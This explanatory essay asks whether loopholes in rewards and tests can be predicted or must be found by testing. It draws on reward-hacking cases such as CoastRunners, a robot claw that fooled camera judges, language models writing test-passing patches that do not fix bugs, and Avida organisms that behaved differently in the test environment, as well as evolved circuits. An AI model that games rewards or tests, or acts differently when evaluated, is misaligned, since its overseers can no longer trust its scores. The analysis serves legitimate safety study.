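# Can prediction replace physical testing in finding loopholes?

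## What has to be known to find a loophole

A loophole is a way to score well on a rule, a test or a reward while defeating its purpose. A well-known example in artificial intelligence comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which the program (the "agent") tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more of a numerical reward, in this case the game's score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

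Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system uses a loophole to obtain reward. The loophole is in the specification, which is the rule, reward function, test or contract that decides what counts as a good score. The evaluator is whatever applies the specification, such as a program, a sensor, a trained model, a person or an institution. OpenAI's agent found the lagoon by playing the game repeatedly. People disagree about whether a capable enough reasoner could find such loopholes without trying them, by working out what follows from the rules.

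### The rule, the world and the evaluator

Planning the lagoon circuit in advance requires knowing what the specification scores, what actions do in the world, and how the evaluator responds.

CoastRunners players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and they earn nothing directly for progress round the course. A suspicious reader of these rules could see that a player might score well without racing well. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark on that basis. This is weak evidence against prediction, since nobody was looking for a loophole, but it suggests the loop was less obvious beforehand than it seems now. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warn about this hindsight bias in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, their collection of stories about simulated evolution producing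 results its experimenters didn't expect.

A reader can't predict the circling in the lagoon from the scoring rule alone, though. Suppose each target is worth *v* points, one circle takes *T* seconds and a target needs *r* seconds to reappear. Circling three targets then earns 3*v* points every *T* seconds, provided *T* is at least *r*, and it beats racing if the total over the whole session exceeds the points from a normal run of the course. The rule gives *v*, but *T* depends on the map and on how the boat handles, *r* depends on the game's timing, and the scheme works only if three targets are close together with room to turn. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI Finds A Way* that analysing the reward function is not enough by itself, because the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been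 no lagoon.

This case had two evaluators, the game's own scoring and a neural network that read the score. OpenAI trained the agent through a platform for connecting AI systems to ordinary software. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that browser games of this kind stored their scores in too many different ways for a program to pull the number out of memory, so the platform used the network to read the digits off the screen and pass them on as reward. If the network had regularly misread some pattern on the screen as a higher number, that would have been a separate loophole, and thinking about boats would not have revealed it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent found such a loophole.

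Sometimes the loophole lies entirely in the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it, and the researchers had to add visual depth cues before the judges could tell the difference. Someone planning this trick would need to know very little about grasping, but would need to know where the camera was and how people see depth on a flat screen.

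In another case from the same collection, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different enough from the ones it had already seen. The agent got out of its first room but then stayed in the starting town, near some animated water, flowers and wandering characters, because the animation kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold for "new", the agent went off to explore. A reader who knew only that the reward was for novelty might well have worried about something like this, but whether this animation would count as new depended on how much it changed the pixels and where the threshold was set.

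When all three kinds of knowledge are on paper, the reasoning can be short. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a miniature CoastRunners on a board of square cells. The boat moves round a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow earns 3 points, and every step costs 1. A full lap therefore takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, which is half a point per step. Stepping onto one arrow cell and back off again takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also half a point per step. Over an episode of 100 steps both come to 50 points, but one boat has sailed twelve and a half laps and the other has gone nowhere. (Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports 10 points for clockwise sailing on the same board, which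 fits the arithmetic if the run lasts twenty steps.)

Leike and colleagues also identify the general fault, which is that the reward is not potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns every position a value, Φ, and gives the agent Φ(new position) − Φ(old position) for each move. If later rewards aren't discounted, the rewards along any route that returns to its start then add up to zero, however often the agent repeats it. DeepMind (2020) applies the same diagnosis to CoastRunners, explaining that bonus rewards given on the way to a goal can change which behaviour is best unless they have this form. A designer can therefore check, before running the agent, whether any closed loop that doesn't complete the intended circuit has a positive total reward. This takes a minute on an eight-cell ring, but in CoastRunners it again requires the map and the timings.

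### Four ways to learn these things

The calculation on the ring is a prediction, which means it works out what would happen without trying it on the real system. Every prediction relies on a world model, which is anything that represents what actions will do, such as a physics simulator or an AI system's general knowledge.

In a software run, by contrast, someone executes code and sees what it does. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from an agent's trained neural network and moved in small steps through nearby settings of its weights. This search exposed a reward-hacking strategy in one of the AI Safety Gridworlds.

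Software runs count as real tests because they can prove a prediction wrong. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known computer science result that, for many programs, nobody can tell the outcome without running them. This result is about programs in general, and a person can trace many of them by hand, including the ring. But a software run isn't a physical test, since nothing outside the computer has to move, nothing breaks, and another attempt takes almost no resources. CoastRunners is software, so playing it tested the real system, and the agent needed many tests but no physical experiments.

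When the code simulates something else, such as a robot, running it tests the simulator but only predicts how the robot will behave. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the physics calculation and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The twitching exploited a real loophole in the program, but it would not have worked in real water.

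Physical experiment means acting on the real system and measuring the result. Some behaviour seems to need it, such as that of an electronic circuit which artificial evolution unexpectedly turned into a radio. The remaining way to learn is passive observation, which means studying records or watching others without intervening. OpenAI's platform could record people playing its games, and the company found such recordings very useful for giving agents a sensible starting point. But they would have been little help in finding the loophole in the lagoon. OpenAI remarks that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, and that an agent which imitated them would do so too. Recordings might show a target reappearing, but they would seldom show the score from an hour of circling, because hardly anyone would have circled for that long.

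### Proposing, confirming and tuning

Finding a loophole can involve three separate jobs. Someone has to propose a candidate, which is an untried behaviour that ought to exploit a loophole. Someone then has to confirm that it works and, in many cases, tune it until it works reliably.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the gap between the first two jobs. The specification was a set of software tests. A model receives a bug report, writes a change to the code (a patch), and earns its score if the tests pass. Rajan asked a language model for patches that would pass without fixing the bug, and showed it the tests and the beginning of the correct fix. The model proposed 127 patches, of which 25 passed when Rajan's system ran them. Five of those were the correct fix, apart from trivial differences, and two more behaved just like it on every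 input tried. The other 18 passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. So only about one proposal in seven worked as an exploit, even though the model could read the tests. (Some AI agents also read the code that does the scoring.) Confirming an exploit meant checking both that the behaviour scored and that it departed from what the designer wanted. A stronger model, given the same instructions, found working exploits for more than twice as many tasks, so the one-in-seven figure reflects the model used as much as the difficulty of the job.

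Tuning mattered a good deal in CoastRunners. The idea of circling wherever targets come back is simple, but carrying it out meant steering a boat through a crowded lagoon so that it met each target at the right moment. The game ran in real time, and the lag between screen and keystroke kept changing. Even someone who knew *r* to the millisecond would probably have needed a few attempts.

A behaviour can also look like a finished exploit without being one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the boat ring, with episodes of 50 steps, and did not tell them the objective or what earned reward. In one episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells after step 36, and continued even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps. Çağatan and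 Zhao classify the two-cell loop as reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged only about 9 points per episode, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24 out of a possible 25 or so. Moving cleanly back and forth from the start would have scored as much as the laps. GPT-5-mini had not been given the scoring rule, so its loop is not evidence that a model can derive a loophole from one.

### Two views and two questions

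One view is that loopholes lie in details that no description of a system captures, so a searcher can find them only by acting and seeing what happens. Another is that the specification and the facts about the world determine which behaviours will exploit the specification, so a good enough reasoner can work them out beforehand.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two versions of the question. The strong version is whether a reasoner can find a working loophole with no tests. The weak version is whether it can find one with far fewer tests than trial and error would take. An argument that rules out the first may not rule out the second.

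*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis about advanced AI and practical experience in general, argues that experience helps only by revealing how an environment is built. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre square is a good opening without first playing random games. One commenter called this a straw man, saying that people who insist on experience don't reject theory and ask only for some contact with reality. Ruthenis conceded that there is a sliding scale.

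Another commenter argued that no intelligence could play a pinball table at expert level on the first try if it had seen only a photograph of the table, because the ball's path depends on worn bumpers and small irregularities in the surface. But the commenter thought a clever player could skip the thousands of games a human needs by watching the ball cross the table from several directions, or by scanning the table with good sensors. Ruthenis replied that if a scan is enough, practice itself isn't essential.

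By then the two agreed on the weak form, at least for pinball. They still disagreed about how much of the necessary detail existing records contain. Ruthenis thinks that the laws of physics leave traces in nearly all data, so a better reasoner could extract far more from what people have already collected. The commenter replied, in effect, that for complicated physical systems the calculation takes more resources than building the system and testing it.

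In CoastRunners, nobody would have found the lagoon from the scoring rule alone. A careful reader who also had the map, the timings and the game's code could plausibly have worked out in an afternoon that the boat should circle there. They would then have needed some runs to get the steering right, though surely far fewer than an agent that began by pressing keys at random.

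## The case that loopholes must be found by testing

Electronics offers better evidence than pinball that a system's behaviour can depend on details missing from its description. In two experiments, researchers ran an automatic search on real circuits and then analysed the resulting circuits to find out how they worked. In both experiments, the circuits relied partly on things that no circuit diagram showed.

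Both searches used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and make the next generation by mixing and randomly altering the better scorers. The algorithms contain no theory of electronics and need only a score for each candidate. Here, the scores came from physically setting up every circuit and measuring what it did.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

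*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The circuit had to put out a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip on which software can change what each small logic cell does and how the cells connect. Thompson used a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip, with 1,800 bits of settings.

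This would be easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. The cells had to time intervals far longer than their own delays, which many people thought couldn't be done.

Each generation held 50 candidate circuits. To test one, a computer loaded its settings onto the chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the total output voltage during each burst. Each test took about five seconds, so the 250,000 tests over 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best of the original 50 circuits held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and some later ones produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd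 to a digital designer. By around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone and the output switched cleanly between the tones.

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether performance fell. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, so anyone reading the wiring diagram would have judged them irrelevant. Yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their outputs constant, and much worse in the case of one cell whose output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells were affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

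The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been through during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. The circuit had no time reference except the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

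Thompson next loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 percent of its score, so the design was partly tied to one patch of silicon. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. Those generations took about 5,000 tests, or roughly seven hours, which is 2 percent of the 250,000 tests in the original run. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes a similar search on the same type of hardware, in which the circuits' frequencies depended on the individual piece of silicon as well as on temperature.

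Thompson's circuit did its intended job, so it is not a loophole. It is relevant here only because it shows how much physical structure a seemingly complete description can leave out. A prediction based on the circuit diagram would have been wrong even though the diagram listed every cell and wire.

The scoring did contain a small loophole, which Thompson closed. The score was proportional to |*k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀|, where *S*₁ and *S*₁₀ are the summed voltage readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. A useless circuit that passes its input straight to its output should score zero, since a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with *k*₁ and *k*₂ both set to 1, such circuits scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the discrepancy and set the constants about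 0.7 percent apart to cancel it. An engineer could have guessed beforehand that an analogue instrument wouldn't respond identically to both tones, but it would have been harder to predict that such a small error would trap the search, and the right correction had to come from measurement.

Thompson argues that engineers can usually predict what their circuits will do because they design them to be predictable. They divide a system into parts they understand, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and build up from there. To design the tone circuit on paper without those restrictions, someone would have to solve the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the design. But the restrictions that make a system predictable also exclude most of what the hardware can do. Someone who looks for loopholes by reasoning, and assumes that logic gates only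 do logic, will never consider the behaviour Thompson found.

### The circuit that became a radio

The other experiment did produce a working loophole. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board with programmable switches that could connect components in any combination. Layzell fitted it with ten transistors and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally time an oscillator with a capacitor that releases its charge through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out and hoped the search would find another way to keep time.

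Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, which gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore decided to reward a strong output of any kind, even if it was only noise. The resulting fitness function, which is the formula for the score, was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz

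fitness = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below.

Here *a* is the average strength of the output and *f* its average frequency, over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, or 2 milliseconds in total. The fraction compares the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, and equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target, and falls by one hertz for each hertz of error in either direction. A converter turned frequency into voltage, and the constant *k* was chosen so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts. A steady signal on target therefore adds 3 points to *a*, and a steady signal at 20 kHz still adds 3 × 20/25 = 2.4.

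Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. Bird and Layzell attribute this to the circuits amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals held steady long enough during the 2-millisecond scoring period to earn a good score. The converter responded to anything above 10 millivolts, so even a faint radio signal could register.

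A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open programmable switch, which an engineer would treat as a break in the circuit. The switch's impedance of at least 100 million ohms made it a very sensitive input. Many of the boards' non-oscillating circuits reacted to people for the same reason. If someone held a hand nearby, the output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

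Some circuits also depended on other equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the true oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. They started again when the computer set them up afresh, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if it set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think these circuits depended on some starting condition, such as a trapped charge, that only one sequence produced.

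### What a simulator leaves out

Bird and Layzell argue from this that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is "practically impossible". To simulate a circuit in its surroundings, a programmer must state how each outside influence changes the circuit. Nobody can list all the influences, and trying to include them all would make the simulator too slow to use, so the programmer includes the ones that seem relevant. A search inside the simulator can combine those influences in new ways but can't add to them. If Layzell had evolved the oscillators in simulation, the radio would not have evolved, because someone simulating ten transistors has no reason to include the laboratory's PCs.

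The true oscillators are the best evidence for this. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency shifted by as much as 30 percent. The circuits depended on properties of the individual transistors, which a data sheet for the type does not list. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware (the unintended storage of small amounts of charge between neighbouring conductors), and the simulated circuits did not oscillate at all. The researchers knew the board intimately, had working circuits to copy, and had tried to include the hidden physics, but they still missed something. They suspected the programmable switches, whose internal circuitry they could not probe.

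In the oscilloscope case, by contrast, the circuit worked in simulation once the researchers added a single resistor to stand in for the instrument. Adding it required no new physics, but nobody would have thought to do so before someone unplugged the oscilloscope and saw the circuit stop working.

Harding, Miller and Rietman, in *Evolution in Materio*, treat the difficulty of modelling as a reason to let a search work directly on matter. They argue that the real process is faster than its simulation, and that any solution the search finds is by definition one that physics allows. Another attraction they list is that "we do not need to pre-compute anything". They add that researchers still didn't fully understand which properties of the chips the evolved circuits had exploited, and so couldn't design such circuits deliberately.

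Their survey also contains a case that counts against the argument from omitted interactions. Thompson and a colleague, Wasshuber, evolved logic circuits made of single-electron transistors entirely in simulation. Such simulations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero, but theirs assumed 0.34 degrees above it, which is too warm for these devices and introduces significant thermal noise. Engineers normally regard this noise as a nuisance, but the search used it to build a working logic gate. The search could do this because the simulator happened to include the noise.

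Bird and Layzell's argument is therefore strongest against a search confined to a fixed simulator, and weaker against someone who can choose what to simulate, look at the laboratory and revise that choice. Such a person already knows that computers emit radio signals and that a length of copper can receive them. But they lack a reason to connect those facts to an oscillator, and a way to calculate how strong the effect will be. The calculation is even harder for chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow rapidly.

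### The part a reader could have foreseen

A careful reader could have predicted a good deal about the radio from the formula in the specification. The formula rewards amplitude whether or not the circuit oscillates, and Layzell included that reward deliberately. It uses only 2 milliseconds of output, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and has no term for where the signal comes from. The reader could have concluded that a circuit might score by picking up a steady signal from somewhere else and amplifying it. Using the arithmetic above, the reader could also have worked out that the signal need not be very close to 25 kHz, since any steady signal between 12.5 and 37.5 kHz gets at least half the bonus.

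The researchers had already foreseen a loophole of this type. They put the 60 Hz threshold in the formula to keep out mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British wiring spreads through any laboratory. They had realized that an outside signal could leak into the circuit and score as an oscillation, and they blocked the most familiar source but not the PCs. This seems to me the most instructive detail in the experiment, because the researchers predicted the right category of loophole and still missed the one that occurred.

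The formula does not show, however, that the PCs emitted a usable signal, that the board's tracks would receive it, or that an open switch would make a good input. A suspicious reader could have narrowed the question in a few minutes by passive observation, holding an aerial near the bench and looking at what it picked up. It would still have taken a trial to find out whether ten transistors could amplify that signal past the 10-millivolt threshold, and probably several trials, given how changing the transistors affected the true oscillators.

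A loophole in a physical circuit can also be almost entirely predictable without testing. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* met their goal by aliasing. An instrument that samples a fast signal too seldom can register it as a slower one, much as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. These circuits produced a multiple of the target frequency, which the evaluator recorded as the target. Aliasing is covered in textbooks, so anyone who knew how the evaluator took its samples could have proposed the trick without running a test. Layzell's frequency converter ruled out aliasing from the start.

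Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases from across machine learning, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers, as evidence that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They are probably right. But people rarely report the loopholes they notice in a design and close, and a collection of surprises leaves these out. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of loopholes people foresee.

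### Failures that nobody has thought of

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses the example of rockets to reach a conclusion close to Bird and Layzell's. His *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, responds to the idea that an AI system could practise in a simulated world until it far surpassed people at real tasks. No one can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders must decide what to leave out, and to decide well they need to know how rockets fail. For example, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or someone may order a part that can't stand the heat. Lee argues that if the builders know about a danger, they can probably avoid it in the rocket without a simulator, but if they don't, they are likely to leave it out of the simulator.

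The same gap in knowledge therefore causes errors in both the design and the check on the design. This is a concern for loopholes because the person who wrote a specification often also builds the model for testing it.

But Lee's dilemma overlooks failures that a simulator can reveal without its builders having anticipated them. A simulator that includes a moving liquid, a tank and a steering system could show the rocket veering off course even if its builders had never thought about sloshing, because the sloshing would follow from the equations. The argument still holds for failures caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as the part that someone ordered by mistake.

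Lee accepts that simulation helps when it is checked against real data. Waymo, the driverless-car company, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee credits the quality of the simulator to the real driving, which gave engineers something to check it against. That is a thousand simulated miles for each real one, which fits the weak claim for prediction rather well, because the real miles were indispensable and the simulator greatly extended their use. Roboticists likewise test simulated findings on real machines. Lee also exempts games, because a program that wins at chess on a computer has won a real game of chess.

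### Surprise and confoundment

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that experiments in economics can teach us something that models can't. A model can surprise its builder, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of assumptions, but the builder can in principle trace any result back to those assumptions. An experiment can also confound, which is Morgan's term for producing a result that existing theory doesn't explain. Others have since extended her argument to computer simulation.

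Her example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. Chamberlin gave participants cards stating the prices at which they could buy or sell, and let them bargain. Standard theory predicted a particular price and number of sales. The average price was lower than predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. Morgan points out that the results could differ from the theory only because the participants were free to depart from it. Had the rules forced them to trade at the predicted price, the experiment would have reproduced the prediction. A test for loopholes must likewise permit moves that the designer did not have in mind, or its result will be reassuring but nearly useless.

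Morgan also argues that experiments support stronger conclusions about the world because they are made of the same stuff as the world. Chamberlin's traders were people, like real traders, whereas an economic model consists of mathematics. The philosopher Wendy Parker replied that the two systems need to be alike in the relevant respects, which need not be material ones (summarised in French and Murphy, 2021, *The Value of Surprise in Science*). The evolved circuits support her view. Two nominally identical transistors are made of the same stuff in any ordinary sense, yet swapping one for the other could change the frequency by 30 percent. A physical test on a duplicate board would have used the right materials and might still have given the wrong answer about the original.

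In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) agrees with Parker and also disputes the claim about surprise. One of her examples is a loophole. Researchers using Avida, a program in which pieces of self-copying code compete for computer time, wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed it if the mutation had made it fitter, but the population kept adapting. Some of the code had evolved to perform worse when it received the inputs that marked the test environment, so it passed the test and survived. The researchers did not foresee this, even though they had written the whole environment in which it happened.

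This is a good answer to the view that simulations contain only what their authors expect. It gives less support for doing without testing, because the researchers learned of the trick by running the program. Parke also concedes that physical systems probably put us in a much better position to discover hidden mechanisms at the level of atoms, molecules or individual parts. Thompson's disconnected cells are one such mechanism.

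Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, distinguishes simulations from experiments by what the researcher acts on. Someone who simulates an oscillator neither intervenes in the oscillator nor observes it. On this account, a simulation can model a possible experiment, and may do so very well, but the programmer's assumptions have already determined the reaction it shows.

The radio didn't confound anybody in Morgan's sense. Physicists had understood radio reception for about a century, and the explanation was straightforward once Bird and Layzell thought of it. The oscillators are a less clear case, because the researchers never worked out exactly how the circuits kept time, but nothing suggests that they broke any known law. In both cases, the practical difficulty was finding out which known effects were at work in one particular board, and how strongly. Better instruments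 or a more capable reasoner could make that easier.

Parke thinks the choice between experiment and simulation should depend on how much we already know. Chemists understand bonding well enough to calculate how the angles in a familiar molecule will change when one atom replaces another, so she sees nothing to gain from doing the experiment. For a new combination of drugs, she would trust a trial in mice or people over a simulated body. Layzell's board, with ten transistors and some switches, looks simpler than the molecule or the body, but in 2002 too little was known about how it would behave to trust a simulation over a physical test.

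## The case that loopholes can be worked out in advance

In Parke's example, chemists can skip the experiment on a familiar molecule because they already know how its bonds behave. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis generalizes from cases like this, arguing that anyone who got the same facts without practice could act just as well as someone who had practiced.

### From structure to action

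Ruthenis starts with heuristics, which are rules of thumb of the form "in this environment, with this goal, this action tends to work". Ruthenis claims that a heuristic *h* depends only on the structure of the environment, *E*, and the goal, *G*, so *h* = *f*(*E*, *G*). Practice would be indispensable only if the function also needed a set of training episodes in which someone tried actions and saw the results. Those episodes came out of the environment, so whatever they reveal about it is already part of *E*, and a person who knew *E* completely would gain no information from them.

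In Ruthenis's tic-tac-toe example, the structure is known. The board has eight winning lines. The centre square lies on four of them, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, which is why the centre quickly looks best. Ruthenis calls it only a pretty good move, which is fair, because counting lines doesn't prove that any opening is best. With perfect play, every opening leads to a draw. Proving that requires following the game through a great many continuations, which takes much longer than counting lines but still doesn't require an opponent. Likewise, people who hear a new theorem in a field they know don't learn to use it by writing random strings of symbols and checking which ones are valid.

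The argument applies quite directly to loopholes. Let *G* be a high score under the specification, and let *E* include the evaluator and the rest of the world. Then *E* and *G* determine which behaviours will score well before anyone has tried them. The searcher also has to know what the designer wanted, to tell a loophole from a genuine success. For the eight-cell boat ring, *E*, *G* and what the designer wanted can all be described in one paragraph.

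This seems right as a point of logic. Ruthenis also gives two reasons why people find it hard to believe. In most practical cases, trying things is the easiest way to learn how an environment works. People's intuition is also faster than their deliberate reasoning, so someone who tried to calculate each muscle movement in a fight would lose. Neither fact shows that calculation is impossible, and a reasoner with far more capacity for deliberate thought might find it worthwhile more often.

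Someone raised rockets as a counterexample, since engineers blow up a lot of prototypes. Ruthenis replied that engineers could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, including ones that don't involve rockets, and then build a working rocket on the first try. They don't, because it would usually cost far more. This argument supports skipping the prototype, but it still requires laboratory measurements.

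### A pinball table known only from a photograph

Ruthenis's formula takes *E* as given. The pinball objection is that in practice nobody is given *E*, since a photograph of an unfamiliar table doesn't show the wear on its bumpers. The commenter's shortcut of watching the ball cross the table would also have to include shots that hit each bumper from different angles, to expose hidden flaws.

Ruthenis answered that sensors could replace play. Photographing the table more closely is passive observation, and it might reveal every dent in the surface. But finding out how a bumper rebounds probably means pushing something against it, which is a physical experiment even if it happens outside a game. Ruthenis's answer therefore removes the need for practice, meaning the long repetition that builds skill, but not the need for testing.

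The two then disagreed about molecular machines. The commenter expected a superhuman designer to build and measure a library of small structures, then use those measurements to calculate the properties of many more. This would reduce the number of experiments, but never to zero. Ruthenis thought that existing data might be enough, and pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from data that scientists already had, so those data must have contained more than people had extracted.

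AlphaFold supports both sides of the question. It replaced a great deal of laboratory work with prediction, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment. Someone looking for a loophole may not need to run new tests either, because they can use results that other people have already published.

Another participant objected that no one can calculate a whole machine's behavior from the laws of physics, so people use coarser models, and much of their experimenting goes into finding one that works. Astronomers were lucky to have Newton's mechanics, which predicts the motion of the planets well without reference to atoms. Good coarse models are harder to find for rocket engines, and harder still for stock markets.

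### How much a webcam could reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a much bolder claim about what observation can reveal in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and each change gives astronomers one bit of data. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Scientists study the data for ten years and narrow the explanations to two. It is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second picture then arrives and fits the five-dimensional theory. The third forces a major revision of the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

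The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity is living in a simulation on their computer. People work out the senders' psychology, get onto their network and have their laboratories make molecular machines. This takes three days by the senders' clock.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and would be actively considering it, even if it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". But he accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

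A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly thought that a few minutes of ordinary video would be enough to derive Newton's physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. The commenter reasoned that a program that simulates relativity might take fewer than 10,000 bits to write down, and that few programs that short would reproduce the video. Under Yudkowsky's halving rule, about 10,000 perfectly informative bits could pick out one program from all those of that length. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits each, contains more than 7 million bits, which would be plenty if quantity were the only obstacle.

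The computational physicist who blogs as titotal explained why it isn't in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Successive frames mostly repeat one another, so the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty. Worse, the effect that would distinguish Newton's theory from its rivals is far too small for the camera. Newton's law says that any two masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg placed half a metre apart, the force is

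*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds this pull would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. titotal gives about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, but a webcam could detect neither movement. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the pull between the apples. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, so the video appears to count against the idea that masses attract. It fits just as well with a floor that pulls on everything, or a camera in an accelerating spaceship. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory, he needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

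titotal also illustrated the post with an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no reasoner could have been right to infer either theory from those pictures.

Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that his claim was about having a hypothesis in mind, while titotal reads it as a claim about rating that hypothesis as likely. This matters for loopholes because proposing a candidate takes much less evidence than confirming one. Even in the story, a whole civilization thinks for ten years, is left with two theories, and needs a second picture to choose between them. Later the characters learn a good deal by reading about the senders' experiments. They also decide not to look for bugs in the simulation they live in, in case they shut themselves down. They have good reason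 to want a loophole, but they can't risk a failed test and evidently don't trust prediction enough to skip testing.

Real attempts to derive physics from observation have been more modest. In the discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky agreed that one program's success didn't support the claim about superintelligence, and called that success "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The program's makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, in a situation where that was the right approach. In 2022 Columbia Engineering described a program that analyzed raw video of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Four quantities describe its motion, the angle and angular velocity of each arm, and after a few hours the program estimated the number of quantities at 4.7. This is impressive for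 a program that started with no knowledge of physics or geometry, but it couldn't describe its variables in terms that people understood.

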